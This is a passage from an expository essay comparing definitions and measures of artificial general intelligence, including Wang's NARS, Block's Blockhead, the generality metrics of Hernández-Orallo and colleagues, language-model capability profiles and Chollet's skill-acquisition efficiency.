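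If Thursday is busy, however, the robot may take the lift anyway. Other tasks use up most of the processing time, NARS reaches the belief about the lift first, and it has to act before it considers the ramp. If the robot doesn't use the ramp for months, the belief about it may lose priority until NARS drops it to make room for something else, and the robot would have to discover the ramp again. The same request can therefore lead to different routes without any change to the program, depending on what the robot has experienced, how busy it is and what it has forgotten.

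A statistician could get 0.625 from the same eleven trips by a standard method of estimation. But Wang denies that these numbers are probabilities, because probability theory requires all of a system's beliefs to be consistent, and a system with too little time cannot keep them so. NARS also uses its rules to form new beliefs. After trouble with two lifts, it might conclude by induction, with low confidence, that lifts in general are unreliable. It uses the same rules for planning, learning and classifying, which most AI textbooks treat as separate functions.

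Wang concludes that NARS has no algorithm for delivering parcels, only algorithms for the small steps, which it combines differently each time. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, doubts that this differs much from ordinary computing. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentary on Wang's paper, he points out that AI programmers have used heuristics from the beginning. He defines a heuristic as an algorithm for a different problem whose solution is good enough for the original one. By that definition, a program can give imperfect answers and still be an ordinary algorithm.

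Wang's contrast still holds, but only for individual tasks, because he is comparing a fixed way of handling a type of problem with one that changes. NARS as a whole is a program, as Wang admits, and if it were rerun from the start with the same inputs at the same moments and the same random choices, it would do the same things again. So NARS shows at most that a computer can handle each task without a fixed procedure for it. That is enough for his definition, but it does not show that intelligence is something other than computation.

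Wang's reported results for NARS concern how it resembles human and animal minds. Once it receives information about timing, it can model classical conditioning, in which an animal learns to expect one event to follow another, as Pavlov's dogs learned to expect food. It also reproduces several human biases and fallacies, which Wang regards as unavoidable in anything that adapts with too little knowledge and time. He adds that attention and forgetting result from how NARS distributes its resources, without a separate program to imitate them. If so, one mechanism explains several things that psychologists often study separately, which counts in its favor. But these reports come from the system's own designer, and they don't show how many skills NARS can acquire or how difficult those skills can be. His definition doesn't require such evidence, though someone deciding whether to build an AGI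 this way would want it.

### More and less intelligent

*The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) proposes comparing systems' intelligence by how fast their skill changes, rather than by how much skill they have. Wang writes *S*(*t*) for a system's score on some reasonable measure of problem-solving at time *t*, and *S*′(*t*) for the rate at which that score is rising.

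| Type of system | Skill, *S*(*t*) | Rate of change, *S*′(*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | Constant | Zero |
| Typical machine learning | Rises, then levels off | Positive, then falls to zero |
| Adaptive system such as NARS | Need not level off | Roughly constant |
| Superintelligence, as some imagine it | Rises faster and faster | Rising |

Wang does not consider the last row a realistic possibility.

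If one person's score on a Finnish test rises from 79 to 80 in a year and another's rises from 5 to 30, Wang would call the second person more intelligent and the first more skilled. A single test can still indicate how well people learn, because they begin life with fairly similar abilities, so whoever scores higher has probably learned faster. This inference fails for computers, since a program may have had its high score from the day it was installed. Wang therefore wants evaluators to test a machine repeatedly as it gains experience, and on many kinds of task, so that a talent for one doesn't decide the result.

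Wang gives more specific criteria for comparing versions of NARS. Other things being equal, a version is more intelligent if it can express more kinds of knowledge, draw more kinds of inference, sense and act in more ways, or make better use of time and memory. Better training doesn't count, since it improves only the system's skills. These criteria can conflict, for instance when a richer language makes the system slower, and one version may do better in some environments and worse in others. Wang accepts that some pairs of systems can't be ranked by intelligence. He would allow an "IQ" for machines, meaning the percentage of comparable systems that a given system surpasses, but adding another system to the comparison would change the figure.

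Measuring intelligence by the rate of improvement makes it depend on success again. A system whose attempts to adapt always failed would have a rate of zero or less, the same as a calculator or worse. Wang can avoid a contradiction by saying that a system is intelligent if it tries to adapt, and that its success over many environments is evidence of how intelligent it is. The third row of the table also needs a generous reading. A finite system cannot improve at a steady rate forever, because its memory fills up and new skills eventually displace old ones. Wang probably means that its ability to learn something new can remain constant.

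### Three revisions

Bowen Xu, who works in the same department as Wang, has tried to reduce this definition to something all AGI researchers could accept. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) defines an AGI as a computer that can adapt to an open environment with limited computational resources and that satisfies "certain principles". Xu deliberately leaves these principles unspecified to allow for everything researchers still dispute. A researcher might add emotion, causal reasoning, or nothing at all. Xu also includes real-time operation among the disputed principles, because not everyone thinks it essential.

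Xu writes "limited" where Wang writes "insufficient", but the difference is small for AGI. In an open environment, limited resources become insufficient because the system will eventually need more than it has. The difference matters for intelligence in general, which Xu defines without requiring an open environment so that machine learning can qualify. Xu concludes that a typical machine-learning system is intelligent during training but not during testing, because by then it has stopped learning. Unlike Wang, Xu also holds that a system adapts only if its performance tends to improve when the environment is fairly stable. The taxi driver would still count as adapting, since she improved until the bridge closed, but a system that kept adjusting without ever getting better would not.

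How minimal this consensus is depends on whom it has to include. It would suit researchers who already think that learning is essential and disagree about the rest. But it sets no minimum level of performance, so Broad would be an AGI, and OpenAI could not accept that without giving up its charter's definition. Xu fits Morris and colleagues into his scheme by treating their list of principles as empty. That is accurate about mechanisms, but it leaves out the levels of performance that their paper is about.

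Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, thinks Wang's definition is the most important anyone has proposed, but wants to change one word of it. Sand poured into a bucket "adapts" to its shape, and a species adapts by natural selection, but neither is intelligent. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020), he therefore requires that the system itself, or somebody else, can place arbitrary constraints on how the system adapts. A household robot that can learn to do the dishes should also be able to do them without breaking any, or before noon, if its owner asks. It should also be able to set such constraints for itself, like a teacher who decides to finish her marking by noon so that she can write in the afternoon.

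Wang excludes evolution when explaining his definition, though not in the definition itself, and his openness condition already requires a system to accept new tasks. The amendment therefore mostly makes explicit what he intended, but it also requires that a system can choose and compare goals of its own. Thórisson goes further, saying that any generally intelligent agent can explain important parts of what it does and why. That would exclude a system that learned every new task well but could not give its reasons.

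Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University also starts from adaptation but adds a human standard. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) defines an AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus some it can't. By this rule, neither Broad nor Deep is more adaptable, since each can do things the other cannot. Neither is an AGI, because a scientist can do many things that are too hard for Broad and too varied for Deep.

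Bennett also denies that intelligence belongs to software alone. A program's behavior depends on the machine that runs it, and its success depends on its surroundings, including the people who decide what counts as success. The parcel robot's software would deliver nothing in a machine without wheels. If Bennett is right, a structural definition has to describe a whole system in its environment, and reading the source code is not enough to determine whether the system is an AGI.

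### Experts who lack for nothing

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published Thórisson's proposal in 2020 with other commentaries on Wang's paper. In one of these, *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin, then at Imperial College London and Cambridge, agreed with much of Wang's paper but thought that success at difficult tasks should count for more. They argue that his definition may exclude two kinds of intelligent being, the "Resilient Expert" and the "Fragile Genius". A Resilient Expert has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the sun, polarised light on cloudy days and a running record of their own movements. A Fragile Genius is like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but cannot reliably feed or clothe himself. Crosby and Shevlin think most of us are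 Fragile Geniuses, since we would struggle to find food or treat an injury without the culture and technology around us.

The composer is not a clear counterexample. No known procedure produces a great symphony, so he composes with insufficient knowledge, and he does it very well. At home he may be trying to adapt and failing, but Wang counts the attempt. The bee is a harder case. Wang distinguishes intelligence from instinct but not from learning, and he can say that the bee uses both to navigate. Crosby and Shevlin grant that Wang's conditions concern a system's whole situation, whereas the bee example concerns one task.

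They then imagine an expert with ample knowledge and resources in every domain. Whether it would still be intelligent depends on the word "capacity" in Wang's definition. Rapaport reports Daniel Schlegel's remark that, without this word, an action would stop being intelligent once the agent understood it well enough to need no further adaptation. Because the definition includes the word, an expert who could still adapt to something unexpected remains intelligent while everything goes smoothly. An expert who had lost that capacity would still be useful, but it would be a version of Deep with a much longer list of skills. Crosby and Shevlin would probably call it intelligent, and Wang would not.

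Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin argues in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020) that Wang's definition does not stand on its own, because readers need two and a half pages of explanation to learn what "insufficient" and "adapt" mean in it. He thinks this violates Carnap's requirement of exactness. Length alone is not a serious fault, since many scientific definitions make sense only within a theory. A more serious problem is that the explanation still leaves room to dispute which systems qualify. Wang lets a system restrict the *form* of its input but not the *content*. Deep's builders could say that chess positions, protein sequences and geometrical statements are simply the forms it accepts, and that it refuses nothing within them. Wang would surely reject this, and Deep would still fail because it doesn't learn. But if Deep did learn from every game it played,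 Wang would need a rule for telling a narrow language from a narrow set of tasks to show that it was still not open, and he doesn't provide one.

Stone also sees no need for a separate term for general-purpose research. He favors a "big tent" in which researchers with different working definitions, or none, all belong to the field of AI. Wang agrees that other definitions have their uses, which makes much of this disagreement a matter of tone. Their substantive disagreement is about whether AI is a single thing to build. Stone says it is not, and he wants governments to regulate particular technologies in each sector.

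### A table that can hold a conversation

All these structural definitions assume that two systems with the same behavior can differ in intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument for this in 1981. He imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in an enormous table. The table contains a sensible reply for every course the first few minutes of a conversation might take. Blockhead could pass a Turing test of that length, but it only finds replies and prints them, so any wit in them should be credited to whoever wrote the table.

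Nobody could build a complete table of this kind. If the human types a hundred words, and only ten words would make sense at each point, the table must cover 10¹⁰⁰ inputs, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Thórisson makes the same point about action. Someone who walks through a city for an hour meets so many combinations of circumstances that no designer could work them all out beforehand and store the results. Any real machine that copes with such variety must use something more compact than a table. Good behavior over a wide enough range is therefore some evidence about how a system works, so a defender of capability tests can accept Block's argument but deny that it matters much in practice.

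Blockhead also shows why Wang's definition needs the condition that knowledge and resources are insufficient. If its human partner teaches it a new word, Blockhead will use the word correctly two minutes later, because the table has a separate line for conversations in which that lesson took place. To a tester, this would look like learning. But Blockhead has no shortage of knowledge or resources, since its makers prepared every answer in advance. A definition based on learning alone would include Blockhead if evaluators judged learning by behavior.

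Two Harvard psychologists have tested whether ordinary people care about the inner process. In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) taught online volunteers a simple programming language made of blocks such as "move forward", "turn left" and "if path to right". About 60% had never programmed. The volunteers then watched pairs of programs steer a robot through the same maze, with the code visible beside each video, and chose the better program. In each pair, either both programs solved the maze or both failed.

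The researchers designed each pair so that the main difference was that one program took fewer steps, had shorter code, or could solve a larger share of other mazes. They estimated that share by running each program on a large random sample of mazes. When the programs differed in that share, the robots behaved equally efficiently on screen, so only the code could show which program was more general. In the first experiment, the researchers analysed 198 people's choices on nine pairs. In the second, they used sixty pairs and kept 323 of 400 participants after exclusions, some of them unplanned. They asked half of the second experiment's recruits which program "solves more mazes" instead of which was better. The table shows how often people chose the program that the researchers expected, where guessing would give 50%.

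| Advantage of the expected program | Experiment 1, "better" | Experiment 2, "better" | Experiment 2, "solves more mazes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer steps | 96% | 88% | 60% |
| Shorter code | 89% | 66% | 44% |
| Solves more mazes | 62% | 62% | 63% |

People seem to look beyond behavior, since they preferred shorter and more general programs even when the robots did equally well. In a further study with 300 participants, Bigelow and Ullman asked about "agents" instead of "programs" and found no significant difference in the two conditions that depended on the code.

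This is weaker support for a structural definition than it may appear. Participants judged which program was better, and people can consider a program better without considering it more intelligent. The experiment also directed their attention to the code, which people don't normally see when they judge a person or a chatbot. The preference for general programs was modest, and it may not have come from estimating how many mazes each could solve. Across individual pairs, the programs that one group considered better did not reliably match those that the other group expected to solve more mazes. Even if participants valued generality, they were valuing what a program could do in other mazes, which a capability definition can also count.

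The experiments do not test Wang's own claim, because none of the programs learned. "Wall followers", which needed as few as five blocks, were among the most general programs. One of them turns left and steps forward whenever there is a path to the left, and otherwise turns right. It solved more than 90% of the mazes the researchers generated, but it would follow the same rule however many mazes it had already tried.

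## Measuring generality separately from capability

A system might also count as general because of how its successes are spread across easy and hard tasks, regardless of how capable it is or how it works inside. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) call an agent fully general if it succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty, however low, where difficulty reflects the resources a task needs. Broad fits this description well once it has practised. Deep beats everyone at chess but cannot play noughts and crosses, so it does not fit.

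They point out that people readily imagine a savant, who is brilliant at a few things, but rarely imagine "a general system that is not very intelligent", such as an assistant that does a wide range of only simple things. Intelligence tests may encourage this habit. Their designers leave out questions that everybody gets right, because these don't help to rank people. But a specialised machine may fail a question that every person finds trivial.

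Even scores across tasks don't necessarily mean that an agent is general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with an invented example of two agents that each take six tasks, with four questions per task, and average 0.625. The first agent scores something on every task, and its scores have a variance of 0.016. The second scores zero on two tasks, and its variance is 0.203, so the first looks far more general. But the second agent reliably answers the easy questions and fails the hard ones, while the first fails every question in one subject, including the easy ones. The first agent's task scores look even only because of how the examiner happened to group the questions.

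### The success curve

The remedy is to arrange tasks by difficulty instead of by subject. If each task has a difficulty *h*, an agent has an average success rate *ψ*(*h*), between 0 and 1, on the tasks of that difficulty. Plotting this rate against *h* gives a curve, and *capability* is the area under it:

*Ψ* = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*.

A second integral gives more weight to successes on harder tasks:

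*M* = ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h*.

Of all the agents with a given capability, the one with the lowest *M* has packed its successes as tightly as possible at the easy end. Its curve stays at 1 up to difficulty *Ψ* and then drops to 0, which makes *M* equal to *Ψ*²/2. The *spread* measures how far an agent departs from this ideal, and *generality* is its reciprocal:

*S* = √(2*M* − *Ψ*²) and *Γ* = 1/*S*.

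Two hypothetical agents, Step and Flat, are named after the shapes of their curves. Step succeeds at everything up to difficulty 2 and at nothing beyond it. Flat succeeds 60% of the time at every difficulty from 0 to 10, where the test ends.

| | Step | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, *Ψ* | 2 | 6 |
| *M* | 2 | 30 |
| Spread, *S* | √(4 − 4) = 0 | √(60 − 36) ≈ 4.90 |
| Generality, 1/*S* | Unlimited | About 0.20 |

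Flat is three times as capable as Step but much less general. When an agent's curve never rises with difficulty, we can think of the agent as having a breaking point for each kind of task, the difficulty at which it starts to fail. Capability is then the average breaking point, and spread is the standard deviation of the breaking points. Flat might have a breaking point of 10 for 60% of task kinds and 0 for the other 40%, which gives an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 4.90. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this connection for curves that follow a normal distribution.

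Flat could also be an agent that understands every kind of task but makes careless mistakes 40% of the time, and its curve would be the same. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish an agent with gaps from an unreliable one, though most people would call only the one with gaps narrow.

The measure does capture predictability. If two agents are both fully general, the more capable one can do everything the other can, and an employer can predict what each will do from a single number. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the high jump. If an athlete reliably clears any bar up to two metres and none above, we know she will fail at three metres. Knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts doesn't help unless we also know how high the bars were.

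The plain measure 1/*S* overrates the generality of agents with very little capability, because their spread is almost automatically small. Suppose a test covers a hundred subjects, each at every difficulty from 0 to 10, and Deep has mastered three. Its success rate is 3% at every difficulty, so its capability is 0.3, its spread is 1.71 and its generality is 0.59. That is almost three times Flat's generality, although Flat succeeds twenty times as often. An agent that can do next to nothing could even score as perfectly general. The value of 1/*S* also changes with the unit of difficulty, just as the numerical value of a speed changes when we switch from miles to kilometres.

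Hernández-Orallo and colleagues deal with both problems by comparing each agent with others of the same capability. On a test that runs from difficulty 0 to *q*, an agent that does equally well at all difficulties has a squared spread of *Ψ*(*q* − *Ψ*). The least general agent succeeds only at the hardest tasks, and its squared spread is twice as large. The normalised spread is

*s* = √[(*S*² − *Ψ*(*q* − *Ψ*)) / (*Ψ*(*q* − *Ψ*))],

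and normalised generality is *γ* = −*s*, which should run from −1 to +1. As printed, this formula breaks down for the very agents that ought to score well. For Step, with *q* = 10, the fraction is −1, which has no real square root. Since the paper gives such an agent a *γ* of +1, the natural reading is to ignore the minus sign while taking the root and restore it afterwards. Step then scores 1, while Flat and Deep both score 0.

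On the same reading, an agent whose success rate falls in a straight line from 100% at difficulty 0 to 0% at difficulty 10 scores 0.82. An agent with such a score may therefore fail one task in four well within its range, rather than succeeding dependably up to some point and then failing.

### People, animals and programs

The paper applies these measures to 13 sets of results. In the first, 496 volunteers each tried 23 mazes. Each maze was a lattice with yellow dots, and volunteers succeeded by finding the route that collected the most dots. The researchers calculated difficulty from features such as maze size and number of steps. Average normalised generality was only 0.31, and about 13% of the volunteers had a negative score, meaning that they tended to succeed more on the harder mazes than on the easier ones. The researchers suggest that some of these volunteers may have used a strategy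 that suited certain mazes, but with 23 mazes each, luck probably explains some of the negative scores. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, so volunteers who were better at mazes were neither more nor less general than the rest.

The second test asked for the missing letter in a series. The researchers calculated each series' difficulty from how short a computer program for it can be and how long that program has to run. They compared 48 people with 12 programs. Two of the programs looked for arithmetic progressions in the alphabet and did very well overall, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for and missed simple series that followed another pattern, so they were like Deep on a small scale. MagicHaskeller, which works out programs from examples and was not made specially for letter series, scored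 in the middle of the human range for both capability and generality. Programs that gave the same letter every time did badly on both, except for the one that always answered "a", which happened to be the solution to a few easy problems.

| Test | Who took it | Average normalised generality | Correlation of generality with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
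| Recognising distorted pictures | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises, first difficulty scale | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises, second scale | The same programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Computer chess, 2005 | 12 programs | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Computer chess, 2015 | 9 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Atari games, difficulty set by a human player's scores | 23 AI systems and a human | 0.88 | −0.01 |
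| Atari games, difficulty set by ranking | The same systems and human | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Other video games | 23 AI systems | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

Nine of the 13 correlations lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so agents' capability and generality are usually only weakly related. Charles Spearman, who first found the general factor in human test scores, known as *g*, proposed that it is weaker among abler people, whose talents would be more specialised. The 2021 results don't support that idea when generality takes the place of *g*. But generality differs from *g*, which describes how scores vary across a population and doesn't measure how general one person is.

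The correlation of 0.92 is the least informative number in the table. It comes from eight groups of subjects, with the results of 1,472 people pooled into a single point, and the pictures covered a narrow range of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues themselves suspect that the set-up may have produced it. The 2015 chess figures look like a copying error because they are identical to the letter-series figures and contradict the paper's remark that generality was higher in 2015 than in 2005.

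Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and than the AI systems of the time, but their data include exceptions. In an older benchmark of simple learning games, programs that learn by trial and error were more general than people of similar capability.

A larger reservation is that most of these tests contain only one kind of task. A program can score 0.84 for generality on the iris test, which only involves sorting 150 flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. That score means the program gets the easy flowers right, and has no bearing on whether it could do anything else. To assess a claim of AGI, a test would have to cover as wide a range of tasks as the claim does, and none of the 13 comes close. The machines tested are also old, including chess programs from 2005 and image classifiers from before 2020. The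 paper mentions large language models only in passing, as reasonably good at many very simple tasks.

### Whose difficulty?

The argument so far depends on the difficulty scale. If Deep's builders ranked tasks by how poorly Deep does on them, chess, protein folding and geometry would count as easy, and noughts and crosses would be near the top. On this scale, Deep would do every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, so it would be as general as Step. Any system with consistent results can look perfectly general if its own failures define what is hard, so the scale has to be set independently of the system being measured.

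Even an honest choice of difficulty scale can greatly affect the results, as it did for the irises. On the first scale, a flower was difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. On the second, it was difficult if a decision tree, which sorts flowers by a chain of yes-or-no questions, needed a long chain to classify it. Both scales are sensible, but switching from the first to the second moved the correlation from −0.32 to 0.11. For the same programs and flowers, it also changed the most capable program from a neural network to a linear method, and the most general from a type of decision tree to a support vector machine. But for the Atari games, two ways of setting difficulty gave similar results.

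Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer *intrinsic* scales, which come from the task itself or from the resources it needs. The formula for the letter series, for example, uses no human scores, yet it predicted fairly well which series people would find hard. But nobody knows how to apply that formula to negotiating a rent increase, so evaluators of such tasks have to use *extrinsic* scales, which come from how others have done. In the chess tournaments, for instance, an opponent's difficulty was its final score. An extrinsic scale changes when the set of competitors changes. If a laboratory enters fifty copies of one odd program, tasks that suit the program are rated easy and every other competitor looks unusual by comparison.

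Human performance is a more stable reference than the performance of a group of programs, and most people have it in mind when they call a task easy. It also favors systems whose abilities resemble those of humans. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) observe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that language models may solve very hard college mathematics but get basic arithmetic wrong. On a human scale this is a failure of generality, but someone could object that the scale is wrong, because what is easy for a person need not be easy for a network.

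Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, reply that people and machines do tend to fail at the same things once the evaluator has a good indicator of difficulty. Like people, models do worse on longer additions and harder anagrams, and they succeed less often at software tasks that take engineers longer. This is a reasonable defence of having a shared scale, but it doesn't settle how general a given model is, because a correlation allows exceptions and an agent's generality depends on how many there are.

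### Breadth without difficulty

In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), Ben Goertzel had already proposed a measure that needs no difficulty scale, because he wanted a strict way to tell general AI from narrow AI. He restated the idea in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), where he calls breadth "largely orthogonal" to a system's capability.

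The measure starts from *contexts*, each of which combines an environment, a goal and a period of time. For each context *i*, an evaluator works out how much of the goal the system achieves per unit of computing resources, and multiplies this by a weight for how much the context matters. Dividing each result by the total gives shares *p*ᵢ that add up to 1. *Intellectual breadth* is the entropy of these shares,

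*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

which is highest when they are all equal.

With eight equally important contexts and equal use of resources, a weak system that achieves a tenth of the goal in every context has eight equal shares, so its breadth is 3 bits (using logarithms to base 2). A system that achieves everything in one context and nothing elsewhere has a breadth of 0. Because the measure depends only on proportions, the weak system's breadth would still be 3 bits if it became nine times better at everything. Goertzel's measure therefore separates breadth from level of capability as completely as the 2021 measure does.

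Suppose instead that the weak system becomes nine times better in just one context. Its breadth falls to 2.22 bits, although it has lost no ability. The 2021 measure can also fall when a system improves. If Step became able to do chess tasks up to difficulty 10, and chess made up 1% of the tasks, its plain generality would drop from unlimited to about 1.26, while its normalised generality would drop only from 1 to 0.98. The normalised version therefore seems to handle a single extra talent more sensibly than the plain one. Both the breadth measure and the 2021 measure describe how even a system's abilities are, which is not quite the same as how many it has.

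Because Goertzel divides by resources, a system that fully achieved all eight goals would also score 2.22 bits if seven of them took nine times as much computation as the eighth. This result is stranger, since most people would not call a system narrower for being slow at some things.

The more basic difference is that entropy ignores which tasks a system can do. If there are eight contexts, an agent that manages only the four easy ones and an agent that manages only the four hard ones both score 2 bits, while the 2021 measure puts them at opposite ends of its scale. Leaving out difficulty also makes the score depend more on how the contexts are listed. Deep's builders could enter every chess opening as a separate context, giving Deep thousands of equal shares and a high score. They could also pad the tests of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues with chess, but Deep would still fail the remaining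 easy tasks from other fields, and the evaluator would see a curve that starts well below 1.

### Profiles of language models

Most 2021 systems did one job, so a single difficulty scale for that job was enough. Users can ask language models almost anything, so Zhou and colleagues replaced the single scale with 18. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The remaining two measure how unusual a question is and how much time a competent person would need for it. The separate scales distinguish kinds of difficulty that a single number would mix. For example, a question with ten simple additions is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, but it doesn't require better arithmetic.

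Each scale has written descriptions of its levels, from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with sample questions. GPT-4o used these descriptions to label 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. The researchers checked its labels against levels that five people had agreed on, and the average correlation was 0.86. They then ran 15 language models on the questions, from the early Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1, and drew a success curve for each model on each scale.

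As in the 2021 paper, a model's ability is the area under the curve, which here corresponds to the difficulty level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40% but leave the ability score at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would stay the same.

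The curves also contain information about generality, although Zhou and colleagues don't calculate it. On some scales, such as attention and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, success dropped steeply as questions became harder, in much the same way for every model. The curves for knowledge of the social sciences were flatter, so models missed more of the easier questions and got more of the hard ones right. This is plausible because whether a model knows a fact depends on what it has read as well as on how obscure the fact is. But the method partly determines the shape of the curves. The researchers fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to each set of results and gave half the weight to an assumed point of complete failure at level 20. Such a curve would make it hard to spot a model that did better on hard questions than on easy ones.

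Testing the labels by prediction is perhaps the best available answer to the problem of choosing a scale. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from the labels alone whether a language model would answer a question correctly. Given a random success and a random failure, this predictor would rate the success as more likely about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for kinds of task it had never seen and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar material but worse on new tasks. The labels therefore seem to capture something real about difficulty, but they include 18 scales and a measure of how easily one can guess the answer, so any single scale might not do as well.

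Using a language model to decide what is hard for language models could be circular. Prunty and colleagues answer that the labelling model only applies descriptions that human experts wrote. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o did the labelling and was also one of the 15 models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict from the labels. The labelling is probably not the reason, because GPT-4o was also the most predictable when the predictions didn't use the labels.

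Comparing a model's abilities with one another is harder. A model at level 4 for knowledge and level 3 for social reasoning has an uneven profile only if the levels mean the same on both scales. Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb that each level is about ten times rarer among people than the one below. If this holds for social reasoning but each level of knowledge is only four times rarer, one person in 1,000 reaches level 3 for social reasoning and one in 256 reaches level 4 for knowledge, so the model's level 3 would be more impressive than its level 4.

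Romero and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating the right multiple for each scale from the results of school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study. People who take such tests are not typical of humanity, so the researchers used a language model to estimate how the whole world's population would have done. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the errors were small for the best versions. They could not check the estimates for the whole world this way, because nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population. After the correction, current AI systems compared more favourably with people in knowledge than in other abilities.

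In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues found a similar unevenness using 18 scales of their own, chosen for office work and covering memory, self-control, spatial understanding and social skills. Across the six AI systems they profiled, levels differed more between abilities than between model families. If that is right, switching to another company's model will do little to fill the gaps in the current one. Comparing abilities again assumes that levels are roughly equivalent across scales, but Prunty and colleagues define them separately for each ability.

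All these studies score what a system can already do when tested. Broad can learn any simple task, but it would do badly if nobody had let it practise first. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say their measures could also apply to learning, using tasks that require a new skill and whose difficulty depends on how much training and help the system gets. The tasks could then no longer be put in a single order, because some skills depend on others. For example, an animal has to recognise food before it can search for it. A system that seemed to search for food without being able to recognise it would not be a generalist, however its successes were spread.

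## AGI as efficiency in learning new skills

Developers can make a program good at a task by writing enough knowledge of the task into it or training it on enough examples, but its score will then be poor evidence of how it would cope with anything else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, therefore concludes that evaluators should compare the skill a system gains with the knowledge and experience it needed to gain it. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Like Wang, he ties intelligence to learning, but he measures it by results, as supporters of a capability definition do.

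On this view, Deep Blue's victories at chess mean little until we know where its skill came from. As Wang also argued, a high score is evidence of learning ability in a person but not in a machine, because engineers may have supplied the machine's skill. For Chollet, the intelligence was in the engineers who built Deep Blue, and people who complain that the standard for machine intelligence changed after it won have confused a product with the process that made it.

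### What the formula counts

Chollet distinguishes an *intelligent system* from the *skill programs* it produces. For example, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and a trained network that plays one game is a skill program. In his account, only the training procedure can be intelligent, however well the network plays.

His measure uses *algorithmic complexity*, *H*, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *X* when *Y* is already available. For each task, let *S* be the shortest program that performs well enough, *R* the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples alone, and *B* the system as it was before training. *Priors*, the system's built-in knowledge of the task, are the share of the solution that *B* already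 supplies:

*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*B*)] / *H*(*S*).

*Experience*, *E*, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, also divided by *H*(*S*). A repeated lesson counts toward *E* until the system has learned all it contains, so repetition adds more to a slow learner's *E* than to a fast learner's.

*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that neither the starting system nor the training examples supply:

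*GD* = *H*(*S*|*R*, *B*) / *H*(*S*).

Chollet gives the example of labelling points on a line. The system receives two examples, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true", and one of the shortest rules that fit is "true if the number is above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", this rule fails. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. Generalisation difficulty measures how much a programmer would have to change the shortest rule for the old cases to make it work on the new ones.

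Slightly simplified, a system's intelligence is then

*I* = average over tasks of *ω* × *θ* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*),

where *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task and *ω* is how much the evaluator values solving it. The full formula also multiplies each possible course of training by its probability, so a system that only sometimes reaches the required level gets less credit. The average runs over a *scope*, the set of tasks on which the evaluator judges the system. Chollet thinks that a test of general intelligence should use tasks that matter to humans, and he rejects attempts to put every possible intelligence on one absolute scale.

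Relevant built-in knowledge can lower the result in two ways, by raising *P* and by lowering *GD*. Irrelevant knowledge and sheer size lower it by almost nothing, so storing an encyclopedia in a system's memory hardly reduces its measured intelligence at grid puzzles. The evaluator must also choose the tasks and their values, and nobody can compute *H* exactly in general, so the formula is more useful for deciding what a test should control than for scoring real systems.

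Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole intuitive notion can be reduced to it.

### Quick learners that stay weak

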